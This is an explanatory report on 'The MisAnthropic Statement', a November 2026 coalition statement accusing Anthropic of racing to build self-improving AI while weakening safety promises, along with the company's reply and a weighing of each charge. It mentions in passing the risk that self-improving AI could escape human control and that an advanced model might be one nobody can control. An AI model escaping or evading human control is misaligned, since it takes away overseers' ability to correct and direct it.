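On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The coalition says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff, and of quietly weakening its promises. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

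Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement and that the signers rarely agree about AI. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, safety advocates such as Max Tegmark, and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Some signers run AI companies and have commercial reasons to resent Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said they all saw danger in a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

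The center charged that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, had "quietly" dropped its promises to pause alone, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. The first charge describes the problem that Amodei himself calls a tension. The second is true, but "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons the same day. The third is partly true, since Anthropic won changes to SB 1047 before cautiously supporting it, but it also endorsed SB 53.

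In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published ten days after the statement, a spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center" and was showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially. This general defence does not address the charges. Amodei had answered one of them in October, when he told Calvin that Anthropic had changed its safety policy because it needed flexibility. Flexibility may help a company respond sensibly to events, but it also makes the company's actions harder for outsiders to predict.

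Nolan also quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could believe this and still think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, because the company with the most advanced models may be the first to build one that nobody can control. Anthropic would then have to be careful enough for the models it is building, not just more careful than OpenAI or Google.
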